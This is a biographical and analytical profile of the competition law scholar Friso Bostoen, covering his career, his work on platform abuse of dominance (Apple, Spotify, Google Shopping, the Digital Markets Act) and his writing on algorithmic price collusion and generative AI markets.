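# Friso Bostoen: a competition law scholar's career and work on online platforms and AI markets

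## Education, academic posts and the law he studies

Friso Bostoen is a Belgian legal scholar and assistant professor at Tilburg University in the Netherlands who works on competition law and the regulation of digital markets. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, limits what firms may do to gain or keep market power. Bostoen focuses on online platforms, such as app stores, marketplaces and search engines, which connect businesses with customers. Much of his writing is about when a large platform's conduct is an abuse of dominance, which Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits. His later work covers both Article 102 and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law that imposes fixed duties in advance on the largest digital platforms. Since 2024 he has also published on competition in artificial intelligence.

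### From Leuven to Tilburg

Bostoen took his bachelor's and master's degrees in law at KU Leuven, in Flanders, and graduated magna cum laude in July 2016. The fullest account of his student years is Competition Policy International's profile *Friso Bostoen*, written when he was a doctoral researcher. He spent a semester of his master's at the University of Sydney and twice reached the final of a moot court, a mock trial for law students. He also interned in competition law at an enforcer, the Belgian Competition Authority, and at two law firms that represent companies, Van Bael & Bellis and Clifford Chance.

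He began doctoral research at KU Leuven on 1 September 2016, under Wouter Devroe. His entry on researchportal.be, the Flemish research register, gives the project's title as "Abusive practices by online platforms: the position of suppliers under European law". Suppliers here are the app developers, merchants and other businesses that reach their customers through a platform. The register lists two funders for the project, a university research fund and the Research Foundation Flanders (FWO), a public funder that awards doctoral fellowships by competition. His short biographies describe him as an FWO fellow, and Competition Policy International dates that award to 2018, so the university fund probably paid for the first two years before the FWO took over.

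During his doctorate, Bostoen went to Harvard as a Fulbright scholar, where he focused on the regulation of new technologies. He received an LL.M., a one-year master's degree in law, in May 2019. KU Leuven awarded him the PhD in 2021 for a thesis on leveraging by platforms, which means using power in one market to gain an advantage in another.

It is less clear what Bostoen did between his doctorate in 2021 and a fellowship in 2022. The biographies that Tilburg University and other institutions publish list nothing in between. He probably still had a post at Leuven, since researchportal.be shows his doctoral project running until 1 September 2022, and he published two articles that year, one on the EU General Court's *Google Shopping* judgment and one on a Dutch decision against Apple. But a grant's end date is an administrative detail that doesn't establish employment, and the same register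 still lists him as a current member of his old Leuven research group, years after he left.

In 2022–23 he was a Max Weber Fellow in the law department of the European University Institute in Florence, according to the institute's *Max Weber Alumni Bio*. The fellowship is for researchers who have recently finished a doctorate. Tilburg appointed him assistant professor of competition law and digital regulation from May 2023, and he teaches International Competition Law and Regulating Competition there. When Amazon made a last-minute bid for TikTok in April 2025, Bostoen (2025) wrote on Bluesky that he had set his students exactly that scenario the semester before.

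He probably still holds the Tilburg post in late 2026, though the public record doesn't settle it. The profile of him at Tilburg University lists talks up to 18 December 2025 and an article in a 2026 journal issue. CERRE's profile *Friso Bostoen* also gives the Tilburg post as his position, but it is undated. (CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a Brussels think tank where he is a research fellow.)

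### Teaching, advice and public writing

Bostoen has taught competition law at the London School of Economics, Erasmus University in Rotterdam, Waseda University in Tokyo and the University of Trento, as well as at Leuven. His biographies don't list a visiting professorship at any of the first four, so his teaching there could have been anything from a guest lecture to a full course. He also teaches at the Brussels School of Competition, whose *Friso Bostoen* page lists him as a lecturer.

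His work for the think tank CERRE has dealt mainly with AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user with little further instruction. In September 2025, he and Alexandre de Streel, an economist and lawyer, presented CERRE's research on AI at a conference of George Washington University's Competition & Innovation Lab.

Between 14 January and 14 March 2024, Bostoen prepared an expert opinion for the International Transport Workers' Federation and the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, trade unions and charities that promotes workers' rights in supply chains. Tilburg University lists the clients and dates but not the question they asked him, so it is unclear whether the opinion relates to his platform work. On 1 February 2024, he gave the talk *Abuse of platform power* at the Belgian Competition Authority, where he had previously been an intern.

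Much of his early public writing appeared on the CoRe Blog, a competition law blog that he edits for the legal publisher Lexxion. Lexxion's *Friso Bostoen, CoRe Blog Editor* lists 22 posts between March 2018 and November 2020. Four are about Amazon, three are about Apple's App Store, and others cover the European Commission's Android decision against Google, merger cases and the German competition authority's case against Facebook. Some posts led to later publications. A March 2018 post on the merger of the ride-hailing firms Uber and Grab reappeared in 2020 as a publication with the same title, and he expanded a 2020 post on Epic Games' lawsuit against Apple into a longer piece the next year. In his first post, he asked whether consumers can pay too much for free products. He examined that question at length in *Online Platforms and Pricing* (2018), which uses case studies to suggest how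 assessments of abuse of dominance can account for such products.

He also reviews the year's antitrust books, in a series that began on the blog in January 2020 and was still running in 2024, and hosts a podcast called *Monopoly Attack*. Journalists ask him for comment fairly often. In the second half of 2025, he commented on whether a US court would make Google sell its Chrome browser, Microsoft's addition of AI to its office software, and the concert promoter Live Nation's takeover of the Belgian festival Pukkelpop. He follows the American cases closely. In September 2025, he pointed out that the judge in the Google case had called the EU's Digital Markets Act the "Digital Marketing Act", and suggested that the slip might be typical of how seriously Americans engage with European competition policy.

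In 2025 Bostoen and his Tilburg colleagues Bart van der Sloot and Giorgio Monti edited a 306-page open-access volume, *From regulating human behaviour to regulating data*, and wrote its conclusion. All three work on a long-running Tilburg research project, due to end in 2029, that has nearly the same title. The book covers a wider area of law than competition, and it is better evidence of Bostoen's place in that group than of his views on platforms.

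### Prizes

According to his biographies, Bostoen won the AdC Competition Policy Award for 2019. The Portuguese Competition Authority (Autoridade da Concorrência) gives this award for academic research on competition policy (LSE, *Pablo Ibáñez Colomo receives the 2025 AdC Competition Policy Award*, 2025). The biographies give only the award's name and year, so it is unclear which of his papers won.

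Bostoen's doctoral thesis won the Concurrences PhD Award in Law for 2022. Concurrences published the thesis in 2023 as a 364-page book, *Abuse of platform power*.

In 2023 he shared the *Common Market Law Review* Prize for Young Academics with David van Wamel, then a doctoral candidate at Leiden and Leuven. The journal's editorial board chooses one article each year by a young or early-career scholar. The winning article was "The Digital Markets Act: A Partial Solution to Antitrust's Remedy Problem", according to Leiden University's *Common Market Law Review Young Academics Prize 2023* (2024). The pair also published "Antitrust remedies: From caution to creativity" in a different journal that year, and Tilburg University's staff page *dr. Friso Bostoen* lists it among his recent publications.

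### Abuse of dominance under Article 102

Article 102 helps explain the remedy problem in that title. This short article prohibits any abuse of a dominant position in the EU's internal market, or in a substantial part of it, if the abuse may affect trade between member states. It lists a few examples, such as unfair prices and unfair trading conditions, but the list is not exhaustive. The Commission and the courts have had to work out the rest case by case.

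In 2019 Spotify complained to the European Commission about Apple's rules for iPhone apps. Apple takes a commission of up to 30 per cent on subscriptions that users buy inside an app. It also forbade music streaming apps to tell those users that they could subscribe more cheaply on the web, a restriction lawyers call an anti-steering rule. Bostoen covered the complaint on the CoRe Blog in April 2019.

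An authority that takes up such a complaint starts by defining the market, because a firm can be dominant only in a particular market. Apple sells a minority of Europe's smartphones, but the App Store was then the only practical way for developers to reach iPhone owners. The Commission therefore defined the market as the distribution of music streaming apps to users of Apple's devices. Dominance is hard to dispute in a market that narrow. The EU's Court of Justice defines a dominant position as economic strength that lets a firm prevent effective competition and behave to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. A very large market share is usually good evidence of dominance.

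Dominance itself is lawful, so the authority must also show abuse, which takes two broad forms. A dominant firm can exploit its customers or trading partners, for instance with unfair terms. It can also exclude competitors by means other than offering a better product. Competition lawyers use the term foreclosure for shutting rivals out of a market in this way, for example by denying them inputs or access to customers. Spotify's complaint had elements of both forms. Apple runs its own streaming service, Apple Music, so App Store rules that made life harder for Spotify could also help Apple in music. In the end the Commission based its decision on exploitation. It found that the anti-steering rule was an unfair trading condition, neither necessary nor proportionate to protect Apple's commercial interests, and that it left many users paying more than they had to.

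The firm can still justify its conduct. It must provide evidence that the conduct was objectively necessary, for example for security, or that it produced efficiencies that outweigh the harm and benefit consumers. If the firm succeeds, there is no abuse.

All of this happens after the fact. In March 2024, five years after the complaint, the Commission ordered Apple to drop the rule and fined it just over €1.8 billion. (The ceiling for such fines is 10 per cent of a firm's worldwide annual turnover.) The decision bound only Apple, and only for that conduct, though other platforms could draw their own conclusions from it. To stop a different practice at a different app store, the Commission would have had to start again by defining the market.

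### The Digital Markets Act

The DMA drops most of these steps. It lists ten types of core platform service, including app stores and other online intermediaries, search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants. The Commission designates a firm as a gatekeeper if it controls an important route between businesses and users through one of these services. The law presumes that a firm qualifies if it has either an annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU or a market value of at least €75 billion, and offers a core platform service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The firm must meet the user thresholds for three years. A firm above the thresholds can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate one below them after a market investigation.

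A designated gatekeeper must follow a fixed set of duties and prohibitions. One bars certain kinds of self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products over those of rivals that depend on it. Another addresses the rule that Spotify complained about. It requires a gatekeeper to let businesses tell customers they acquired through its service about offers elsewhere, without charging the businesses for this. The Commission designated Apple for the App Store in September 2023, and the duties took effect on 7 March 2024, three days after the Article 102 decision.

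From then on the Commission no longer had to define a market, prove dominance or show that the restriction harmed anyone. Apple could not raise a general efficiency defence either, because the DMA allows only narrow exceptions, such as public health or public security. In April 2025, about thirteen months after opening an investigation, the Commission fined Apple €500 million for breaching the anti-steering duty. Article 102 still applies alongside the DMA, and only Article 102 can cover firms or types of service outside the DMA's list.

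So the DMA is quicker, at least in this instance. It also settles in advance some of what a firm must do differently, which an authority would otherwise have to work out at the end of an Article 102 case. Gatekeepers and the Commission still argue over what a duty requires in practice, and the DMA lets the Commission spell this out for a particular firm in a specification proceeding. In November 2024 Bostoen welcomed the opening of such proceedings as a sign that the Commission was seeking compliance through dialogue.

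A year later he sounded less satisfied. On 26 November 2025 he wrote on social media that it was "wild" that the United States had done more to bring app store fees down through antitrust enforcement alone than the EU had with antitrust and the DMA together. He added that there was a lesson in this somewhere, but did not say what it was. He gave no figures and named no case, though that spring he had been following the American litigation between Epic Games and Apple and had recommended reading the judge's contempt order against Apple in full. The comparison is still awkward for anyone who expected fixed duties to outperform case-by-case enforcement.

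## Doctoral research and book on abuse of platform power

Bostoen has been interested in app stores since his doctorate. In *Abuse of platform power*, his 2021 thesis and 2023 book, he studies what he calls intra-platform exclusion, when a platform excludes suppliers that sell through it. A typical case is an app store that launches its own music app and then puts other music apps at a disadvantage. He treats the exclusion of rival platforms and the exploitation of suppliers as separate problems.

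### From growth to vertical integration

Users won't join a new app store without apps, and developers won't write apps for it without users. Platforms therefore tend to put growth before profit at first. If that works, more users attract more developers, whose apps attract more users. Economists call this an indirect network effect. Bostoen adds that platforms learn from the data they collect and that serving one more user costs them almost nothing. Together, these advantages can give one platform most of a market.

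In *Neutrality, fairness or freedom?* (2018), an article from his doctoral years, Bostoen describes how a young platform needs to attract suppliers, because an empty store is worthless, whereas suppliers depend on a large platform. A large platform can use that dependence to take more of the value suppliers produce. It can raise its commission or integrate vertically, which here means making its own products and selling them through the platform. Apple integrated vertically in 2015, when it launched Apple Music and began to compete with Spotify.

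### Ability and incentive to exclude

A platform can exclude a supplier openly, by removing it, or more subtly, through commissions, search rankings and restrictive terms. Bostoen's 2019 post *Spotify lodges antitrust complaint against Apple* shows fairly clearly that Apple can do this. Spotify normally cost €9.99 a month, but Apple's 30 per cent commission raised the App Store price to €12.99. Apple Music paid no commission and cost about €10. When Spotify removed in-app purchases in 2016 and sent new subscribers to its website, Apple refused to approve the new version of the app.

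Incentive is harder to show. Apple collected about €3.90 a month on each €12.99 Spotify subscription and paid no royalties on it, whereas it has to pay the music industry for what Apple Music subscribers play. Driving Spotify out of the store could therefore have cost Apple money, at least in the short run. Whether Apple had an incentive depends on how many Spotify users would switch to Apple Music, how much Apple would earn from each, and whether Spotify still sells subscriptions in the app, since Apple earns no commission on those sold elsewhere. Bostoen argued that Apple had one because it had market power in app stores but only about half as many streaming subscribers as Spotify, so it could gain by carrying its power from one market into the other.

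He also cites a European Commission consultation in which 90 per cent of responding businesses were dissatisfied with relations between platforms and suppliers. Only 116 businesses responded, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to respond. The empirical case studies he cites are better evidence of harm. They suggest that when platforms compete unfairly with their suppliers, innovation can fall, prices can rise and consumers can have less choice.

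### Leveraging and the tests under it

Using the App Store to help Apple Music in this way would be leveraging. Bostoen thinks that label describes the mechanism well but is a "container term" for several more specific abuses. The distinction matters because each abuse has its own legal test, which determines what an authority has to prove. In the 2019 post, he considered how the main candidates applied to Apple and Spotify.

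Tying means making customers who want one product also take another. The Commission had brought a tying case against Google, which licensed its app store to phone makers only if they also installed its search app and browser. Bostoen thought a tying case would suit Apple poorly, because Apple makes its own phones and has no phone makers to pressure.

Refusal to supply looks more promising, since an authority can treat unreasonable terms as a refusal. But the conditions are strict. Under the leading case, *Bronner*, a 1998 judgment about access to a newspaper delivery network, what is refused must be indispensable to the rival. Spotify could still reach iPhone owners through a web browser, so Bostoen doubted that it could meet this condition.

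He had more hope for margin squeeze, a theory that authorities had used mostly in telecoms and that he proposed for platforms in *Online platforms and vertical integration* (2018). A margin squeeze occurs when a firm charges rivals so much for access, compared with its own retail price, that an equally efficient rival can't make a profit. The test for an app store is whether its own music app would be profitable if it had to pay the store's commission. With a subscription price of €9.99 a month and a 30 per cent commission, Apple Music would have had about €7 left for royalties and other costs. Bostoen didn't say whether that was enough, which depends on Apple's costs. If it wasn't, Apple would have to lower its commission or raise its own subscription price. Margin squeeze is already part of competition law, so applying it to platforms needs no new legislation. But it deals only with prices,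 so it wouldn't address Spotify's other complaints that Apple delayed Spotify's updates and stopped it from promoting a cheap trial.

Bostoen proposes his own category, disruptive discrimination, for conduct that none of these tests catches. It combines unequal treatment on matters other than price with older case law on dominant firms that cut off existing customers. He seems to have in mind cases like an app store that long carried music apps on equal terms but began to reject their updates after launching its own music app. This is a sensible way to fill the gap, because developers who built a business on an open store have more to lose when it closes than those who never had access. It will be difficult to decide how much a platform may change its terms before the change counts as a disruption.

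Whichever test applies, the authority must show harm to competition, and ultimately to consumers. Bostoen expects trade-offs because the same conduct may lower prices but hamper innovation, or raise quality but reduce choice.

### Justifications

Bostoen thinks platforms have better justifications for their conduct than most dominant firms because they have to act as private regulators of everyone who trades on them. *Abuse of platform power* covers four main justifications for exclusion: reducing search and transaction costs, staying financially viable, maintaining the quality of users (including suppliers), and protecting security and privacy.

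An app store with its own music app could offer all four justifications. It could say that a single payment system is simpler for users, that its reviewers have to check every update for malware, and that they keep out shoddy apps. Apple's main defence against Spotify was that Spotify wanted the benefits of the App Store without paying towards it. That is a reasonable argument for charging something, but it doesn't establish that 30 per cent is the right amount. None of the four easily explains why two similar apps should be treated differently. If Apple Music may advertise a trial offer, it is hard to see what security or quality problem arises when Spotify does the same.

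### Non-discrimination, access and break-up

In the last part of the book, Bostoen discusses rules that go beyond Article 102. He says he aims to show the trade-offs in each type of measure, using laws such as the DMA as examples.

His most definite views are on non-discrimination. In the 2018 article he supported equal conditions of access: if an app store's own music app can offer a family subscription, other music apps should be able to offer one too. For search rankings, he preferred requiring the platform to apply the same processes and methods to everyone, which is easier to check than whether a ranking serves users' interests. But he called equal commission rates a "bad idea", because the store would lose its income if nobody paid, while charging everybody would only move money within the firm when the store's own app paid its parent company. Regulators could instead require fair and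 reasonable rates, but he thought the price regulation this involves would be difficult.

Structural separation is a stricter form of non-discrimination, which would stop the owner of an app store from also running a music app. It removes the owner's incentive to favour that app, but also any benefit to users from having one company run both.

The other measures work on different parts of the problem. Data portability would let users take their playlists and listening history to another music service, which makes switching easier but does nothing about the store's terms. Interoperability would let Spotify work with Apple's voice assistant and smart speaker, something Spotify also asked for. Forced access would oblige the store to carry competing apps. Bostoen's doubts about whether Spotify truly can't do without the App Store are relevant here, since he considered it debatable in 2018 that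 platforms are essential to their suppliers. Break-up is the most drastic measure, and he doesn't rule it out. In April 2025 Bostoen (2025) called a spin-off of Instagram a "logical" remedy if the US government won its monopoly case against Meta, though he thought a win unlikely. (The government lost that November.)

In *Understanding the Digital Markets Act* (2023), Bostoen argues that the DMA's two vague goals, fairness and contestability, mean protecting competition within platforms and promoting competition between them. He considers the older rules on abuse of dominance flexible enough for online platforms, but thinks cases were too slow and remedies too weak. In his view, the DMA helps with speed but at best mitigates the remedy problem. He adds that because the DMA leaves gatekeepers almost no room to justify their conduct, everyone has to trust the Commission to use its discretion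 well.

### Reception

Alba Ribera Martínez (2023), a competition scholar at University Carlos III of Madrid, praised the book in *Book Review*. She especially liked its use of research on business strategy, which competition lawyers tend to neglect. She also approved that Bostoen proposes how to adapt each form of abuse, and that he prefers studying each platform closely to applying a single solution to all of them.

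Ribera Martínez's reservation is about the part on regulation, which she found the most theoretical and "less proactive" part of the book. She wrote that it leaves open whether the EU's approach is flawed from the start or just needs careful enforcement. Her criticism seems fair, because a reader who wants to know whether to break up an app store or force it open gets more help from Bostoen's articles on particular laws and cases. The *Common Market Law Review* also reviewed the book, and Bostoen discussed the book in August 2024 on Concurrences' podcast episode *Abuse of Platform Power with Friso Bostoen*.

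### Google Shopping

In two articles from 2022, he applies these categories to real decisions. One concerns Google's price comparison service, which Google displayed at the top of its search results while demoting competing services. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. Persch (2021) reported in *Google Shopping* that the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed Google's challenge almost entirely in November 2021.

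In *The General Court's Google Shopping Judgment* (2022), Bostoen criticised the Commission for never making clear which abuse it was alleging, as it wavered between leveraging and favouring. The General Court chose favouring and then recast it as discrimination, which he called "a sensible choice".

He was less happy with the circumstances the court cited to support its finding, which he calls "plus factors". The court reasoned that Google resembled a natural monopoly and was a "quasi-essential facility", that it had closed an infrastructure that used to be open, and that the EU legislature had chosen non-discrimination rules for internet providers. Bostoen wanted some of these factors specified further and others rejected. He probably wanted natural monopoly rejected, since in 2018 he had thought it the most convincing difference between telecom networks and online platforms. The closing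 of an open system, by contrast, is close to his own idea of disruptive discrimination.

Other lawyers were more worried. Chilling Competition's *The General Court in Case T‑612/17, Google Shopping* (2021) warned that the reasoning could substantially expand Article 102, partly because the court took a duty of equal treatment from cases about public bodies and applied it to a private firm. Bostoen thought the court had picked the right category and needed to refine its conditions, but Elias Deutscher concluded in *Google Shopping and the Quest for a Legal Test for Self-preferencing* that the court had failed to give a clear test at all.

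The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, upheld the judgment on 10 September 2024. It held that self-preferencing is not generally unlawful but that Google's conduct was discriminatory and fell outside normal competition, according to Mondaq's *The CJEU confirms Google Shopping*. *Discriminatory Leveraging Plus* summarizes the resulting test as discrimination plus potential exclusionary effects. This supports Bostoen's preference for discrimination as the category, though the summary at the head of the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment (2024) still lists the older label, "leveraging abuse".

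The remedy has fared less well. Google let its shopping service bid against rivals for the top spots, but complainants called its bids meaningless because Google owned both the bidder and the auctioneer. Bostoen saw much the same problem in equal commission rates.

### The Dutch Apple case

In December 2021 the Dutch competition authority, the ACM, published an order against Apple over dating apps. According to the ACM, almost 85 per cent of app providers, including large companies such as Uber and Booking, paid Apple only $99 a year. The rest sold digital content or subscriptions inside their apps and had to accept extra conditions, including the use of Apple's payment system. The ACM found these conditions unreasonable and ordered Apple to let dating apps choose their own payment provider and refer users to payment options outside the store, or pay €5 million a week up to €50 million, according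 to Wolters Kluwer's *Dutch ACM orders Apple to amend its terms for dating apps*.

In *The ACM's Apple decision* (2022), Bostoen focuses on the ACM's choice to treat Apple's conduct as exploitation of dating apps rather than exclusion. His subtitle, "To boldly go where no enforcer has gone before", suggests how new he thought this approach was. The choice fits his own framework, because Apple has no dating app of its own to protect by shutting others out.

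The Spotify case is more awkward for Bostoen. Apple did have a product competing with Spotify, so this should have been a model case of intra-platform exclusion. Yet in February 2023 the Commission dropped its objection to Apple's compulsory payment system, a move Bostoen called unusual in *Requiem for an objection*, and its 2024 decision rested on unfair terms alone. The most likely reason is that unfair terms were easier to prove. If so, authorities may make little use of refined tests for exclusion when they can impose the same fine on simpler grounds.

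Apple resisted the Dutch order, and the penalties reached their ceiling. The company made significant changes only in summer 2022, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The ACM vs Apple App Store* (2023). In 2025 a Dutch court confirmed that Apple had abused its dominant position (Osborne Clarke, *Dutch Court Confirms Apple Abused Dominant Position Towards Dating Apps*, 2025). Apple said it would appeal.

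### Did the United States do better on fees?

Bostoen was partly right when he said in November 2025 that US antitrust had lowered app store fees more effectively than the EU had. The difference is clearest for purchases that iPhone users make on a developer's website after following a link from an app. Apple at first charged US developers up to 27 per cent on these purchases, but in April 2025 the judge in Epic Games' case found Apple in contempt and barred it from charging any fee on them. In the EU, the terms Apple announced that June still included fees of up to 20 per cent. The Dutch case also did little to lower fees, since Apple charged dating apps 27 per cent when they used another payment provider. Shortly before Bostoen's remark, Google had also agreed with Epic, in a proposed settlement of their US case, to cap many of its fees at 9 or 20 per cent.

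Apple's standard US commission on purchases inside an app was still 30 per cent. Since March 2024, EU developers had been able to choose terms with a commission of 10 or 17 per cent, plus 3 per cent for Apple's payment system. Under those terms, they also owed Apple €0.50 for each yearly installation of an app above a million. The EU was therefore cheaper than the US for some developers.

It is also slightly generous to call Epic's win against Apple an antitrust win. As Bostoen noted in his article on the Dutch case, the judge rejected Epic's monopolisation claim and ruled against Apple under California's unfair competition law. Two weeks after his remark, an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but said Apple should be able to charge some commission on linked purchases. The US did lead in November 2025, but its lead was narrower and less secure than he made it sound.

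The EU's difficulty is close to the one he predicted in 2018. The DMA requires app stores to offer business users fair and reasonable terms but doesn't set a rate, so the Commission argues with Apple about prices. *Access pricing for app stores under the DMA* (Crémer, Dinielli and colleagues, 2025) is about this pricing question.

### Power beyond markets

The book is about markets, but Bostoen has since studied platform power more broadly. *A typology of platform power and its regulation* (2026), written with his Tilburg colleague Inge Graef, divides platform power into power over markets, individuals and society. Power over markets concerns competition and innovation, and Apple's treatment of Spotify is an example. Power over individuals affects workers, consumers and business users. Power over society includes influence on politics and public opinion, and the growing presence of platforms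 in fields that public bodies used to run, such as health and education.

The typology covers harms that a test for exclusion would miss. The dating apps in the Dutch case, for example, were business users that faced bad terms, whether or not anyone was excluding them from a market. The categories overlap, since a developer harmed by an app store is both a competitor and a business user.

Graef and Bostoen conclude that EU law still has gaps despite the recent legislation. Enforcement is slow and complicated, and the rules do relatively little to address power over society. Instead of more laws, they suggest combining the existing ones in a more focused framework, giving enforcement to a single regulator, or both. A single regulator could reduce duplication, but it might not be much faster. The ACM handled the Dutch Apple case alone, and it still took about three years from the start of the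 investigation in 2019 to Apple's main changes, and another three to get a court ruling.

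## Pricing algorithms, generative AI and training data

Bostoen first approached AI through software that sets prices. His main work on the subject is a chapter on AI and competition law in a Cambridge University Press handbook, which Tilburg University dates to 6 February 2025. But he stopped updating the text at the end of January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, and left out generative AI, so the chapter reflects earlier thinking than his 2024 articles.

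Most of the chapter is about Article 101 TFEU, which bans agreements between firms that restrict competition, as well as looser understandings called concerted practices. Price-fixing between competitors is so plainly harmful that an authority doesn't have to prove its effects, but it must still prove that the firms had some kind of understanding. Software can make an understanding hard to find, or let prices align without one.

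### How software changes price-fixing

Members of a cartel have to agree on a price and then resist undercutting it. Bostoen argues that public prices and monitoring software make cartels more stable because they expose cheating quickly. Suppose two shops keep prices high and split a profit of €100 a day equally. A shop that secretly undercuts the other could take nearly all of it, gaining almost €50 a day, until the other shop notices and cuts its price too. Cheating earns about €1,500 if that takes a month, but if software detects the cut within an hour, it earns about €2 and ends the cartel. Public prices alone may help sellers coordinate. Bostoen cites a study of Chile, where petrol stations' margins rose by 9 per cent after the government made them post their prices on a website in 2012.

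Software can also push prices up without any collusion. Bostoen's example is *The Making of a Fly*, a book whose price on Amazon rose above $23 million. One seller's program always priced it just below the other's copy, and the other's program always charged 27 per cent more than the first, so each round of repricing raised both prices by almost 27 per cent. At that rate, a book with an assumed starting price of $100 would pass $23 million after about 52 rounds. Neither seller can have wanted this, so the case is better evidence of careless programming than of a threat to competition.

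Bostoen distinguishes three ways algorithms can coordinate prices, each harder to bring under Article 101 than the one before. In the simplest, firms agree on prices first and use software to carry out the agreement. Two British poster sellers, Trod and GB, agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon. GB set its software to undercut everyone else but to match Trod when nobody was cheaper, while Trod put GB on its software's "ignore list". When the software didn't work as intended, employees complained to each other by email. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority easily proved an agreement in 2016, and Bostoen sees no gap in the law for such cases.

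### A shared pricing tool

Competitors can also rely on the same outside firm for pricing, without contacting each other. Uber sets fares for all its drivers. The American company RealPage recommends rents to many landlords, using non-public data on the rents they actually charge. Lawyers call this arrangement hub-and-spoke, with the software provider as the hub.

The main EU precedent is *Eturas*, a 2016 judgment about a Lithuanian travel booking platform. The platform sent the travel agencies using it a message saying that it would cap their discounts at 3 per cent. The Court of Justice held that sending the message didn't by itself prove that the agencies knew of the cap. If other evidence suggested that they knew, an authority could presume that they had gone along with the cap. An agency could rebut that presumption by objecting openly, reporting the platform to the authorities or consistently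 giving bigger discounts.

Bostoen thinks *Eturas* could support a case against Uber, since drivers know that Uber sets everyone's fares. But Article 101 allows agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers, and a single pricing system may keep waiting times short and cars full. Luxembourg's competition authority accepted that argument for a similar service, Webtaxi, in 2018. RealPage would find that argument harder to use, because landlords can let flats without a common pricing system. The US Department of Justice was still investigating RealPage when Bostoen finished the chapter. It sued in 2024 and reached a settlement in November 2025 that limits the company's use of landlords' private data.

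Later research suggests that he was right to take shared tools seriously. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026), a study of batteries that sell into electricity markets, found that bids move together more closely when the same provider constructs them. Similar bids aren't necessarily high, though. The paper also cites research on rental housing in which a common algorithm took competitors' profits into account when setting rents, which is closer to what a cartel does.

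### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Article 101 is hardest to apply when each firm tells its own algorithm to maximise profit and the algorithms learn that high prices are the most profitable. Bostoen relies mainly on a 2020 simulation by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of how much each one earns in each situation. The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price, though usually less than a monopolist would. When one cut its price, the other punished it with cuts of its own, and both then returned to the high price.

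Pricing algorithms may collude without any human agreeing to it. EU law defines a concerted practice as one in which firms "knowingly" replace the risks of competition with cooperation, and it lets a firm adapt intelligently to its competitors' conduct. Parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Courts have therefore never been able to use Article 101 against tacit collusion, in which a few large firms keep prices high just by watching each other. Bostoen sees algorithmic collusion as a new version of this problem, and possibly a bigger one, because algorithms might make collusion possible in markets with more sellers.

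The Commission has stretched the concept furthest in a case about container shipping companies that announced price rises three to five weeks in advance. It suspected that the announcements helped them reach an understanding, but the companies offered commitments and no court tested the theory. Bostoen doubts that even this theory would cover self-learning algorithms. He thinks few of the new rules scholars have proposed are both sound and workable for authorities and judges.

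It is still unclear how often this happens outside simulations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether the simulated programs really coordinate or whether their high prices are an artefact of how they explore. It also notes that almost all research on the subject covers markets where every firm runs the same algorithm, whereas Bostoen's scenario involves different ones. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people could choose to use an algorithm that colludes when it plays against itself. It found only limited evidence that offering the algorithm made markets more collusive.

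### The German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market that Bostoen cites is a 2020 working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. It covers German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Margins rose by 9 per cent at stations that adopted the software and had local competitors. Where there were only two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted it but rose by 28 per cent if both did.

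Bostoen's figure of 9 per cent comes from an early draft, and the estimates changed before publication. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the paper's four authors, summarised the version accepted by the *Journal of Political Economy* and gave an average increase of about 15 per cent, and almost 40 per cent in markets with two or three stations if all of them adopted. A year later, Ershov (2024) gave 30 per cent for such markets in a webinar. The abstract that Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) published with the final article contains no percentages, but the pattern is the same, with margins in these small markets rising only if every station adopts. That pattern matters more to Bostoen's argument than the exact size of the increase.

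The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such signs appeared within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations met this test. Because stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to isolate the software's effect.

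The study had no data on which software each station used. Neighbouring stations may have used the same product or different products that learned separately, so the study doesn't settle whether the kind of collusion that Article 101 can't reach has occurred outside the laboratory. Where all stations adopted pricing software, they became quicker to match a competitor's price cut, which looks like punishment for cheating. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test algorithms in simulated markets and flag those that punish price cuts to keep prices high. This is difficult because ordinary competitive firms also match a competitor's lower price.

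### Resale prices, rankings and personal prices

Bostoen finds less of a gap in the rest of competition law. Suppliers may recommend a retail price but generally may not impose one, and software helps them spot shops that charge less. The Dutch authority needed no new rules to fine Samsung about €40 million for pressing retailers over television prices, which Samsung had monitored with software. Samsung had also asked shops to switch off programs that matched competitors' discounts.

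Article 102 and the DMA already cover self-preferencing in rankings. Article 102 is less useful against personalised pricing, where a seller charges each customer what it thinks they will pay. Most firms that do this aren't dominant, and the article's explicit ban on discrimination is aimed at how businesses are treated. Privacy and consumer law are more useful, but Bostoen found no evidence that personalised pricing was widespread.

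### Whether to regulate generative AI early

In January 2024 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider adding generative AI to the DMA's list of core platform services. A month later Anouk van der Veer, then a doctoral candidate at the European University Institute, and Bostoen set out the arguments on both sides in *Two Views on Regulating Competition in Generative AI* (2024).

They divide the industry into four layers: infrastructure, foundation models, applications and users. Infrastructure consists of chips, cloud computing and data. Developers use it to build foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that can each support many applications. Users reach the models through applications, and their use helps improve the models. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud, which ran on Nvidia's chips. It sold other developers access to the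 model and also offered its own application, ChatGPT. Most large AI companies work across several layers and depend on competitors in at least one. Google had its own cloud, models and chatbot, but also invested $2 billion in Anthropic, a competing model developer.

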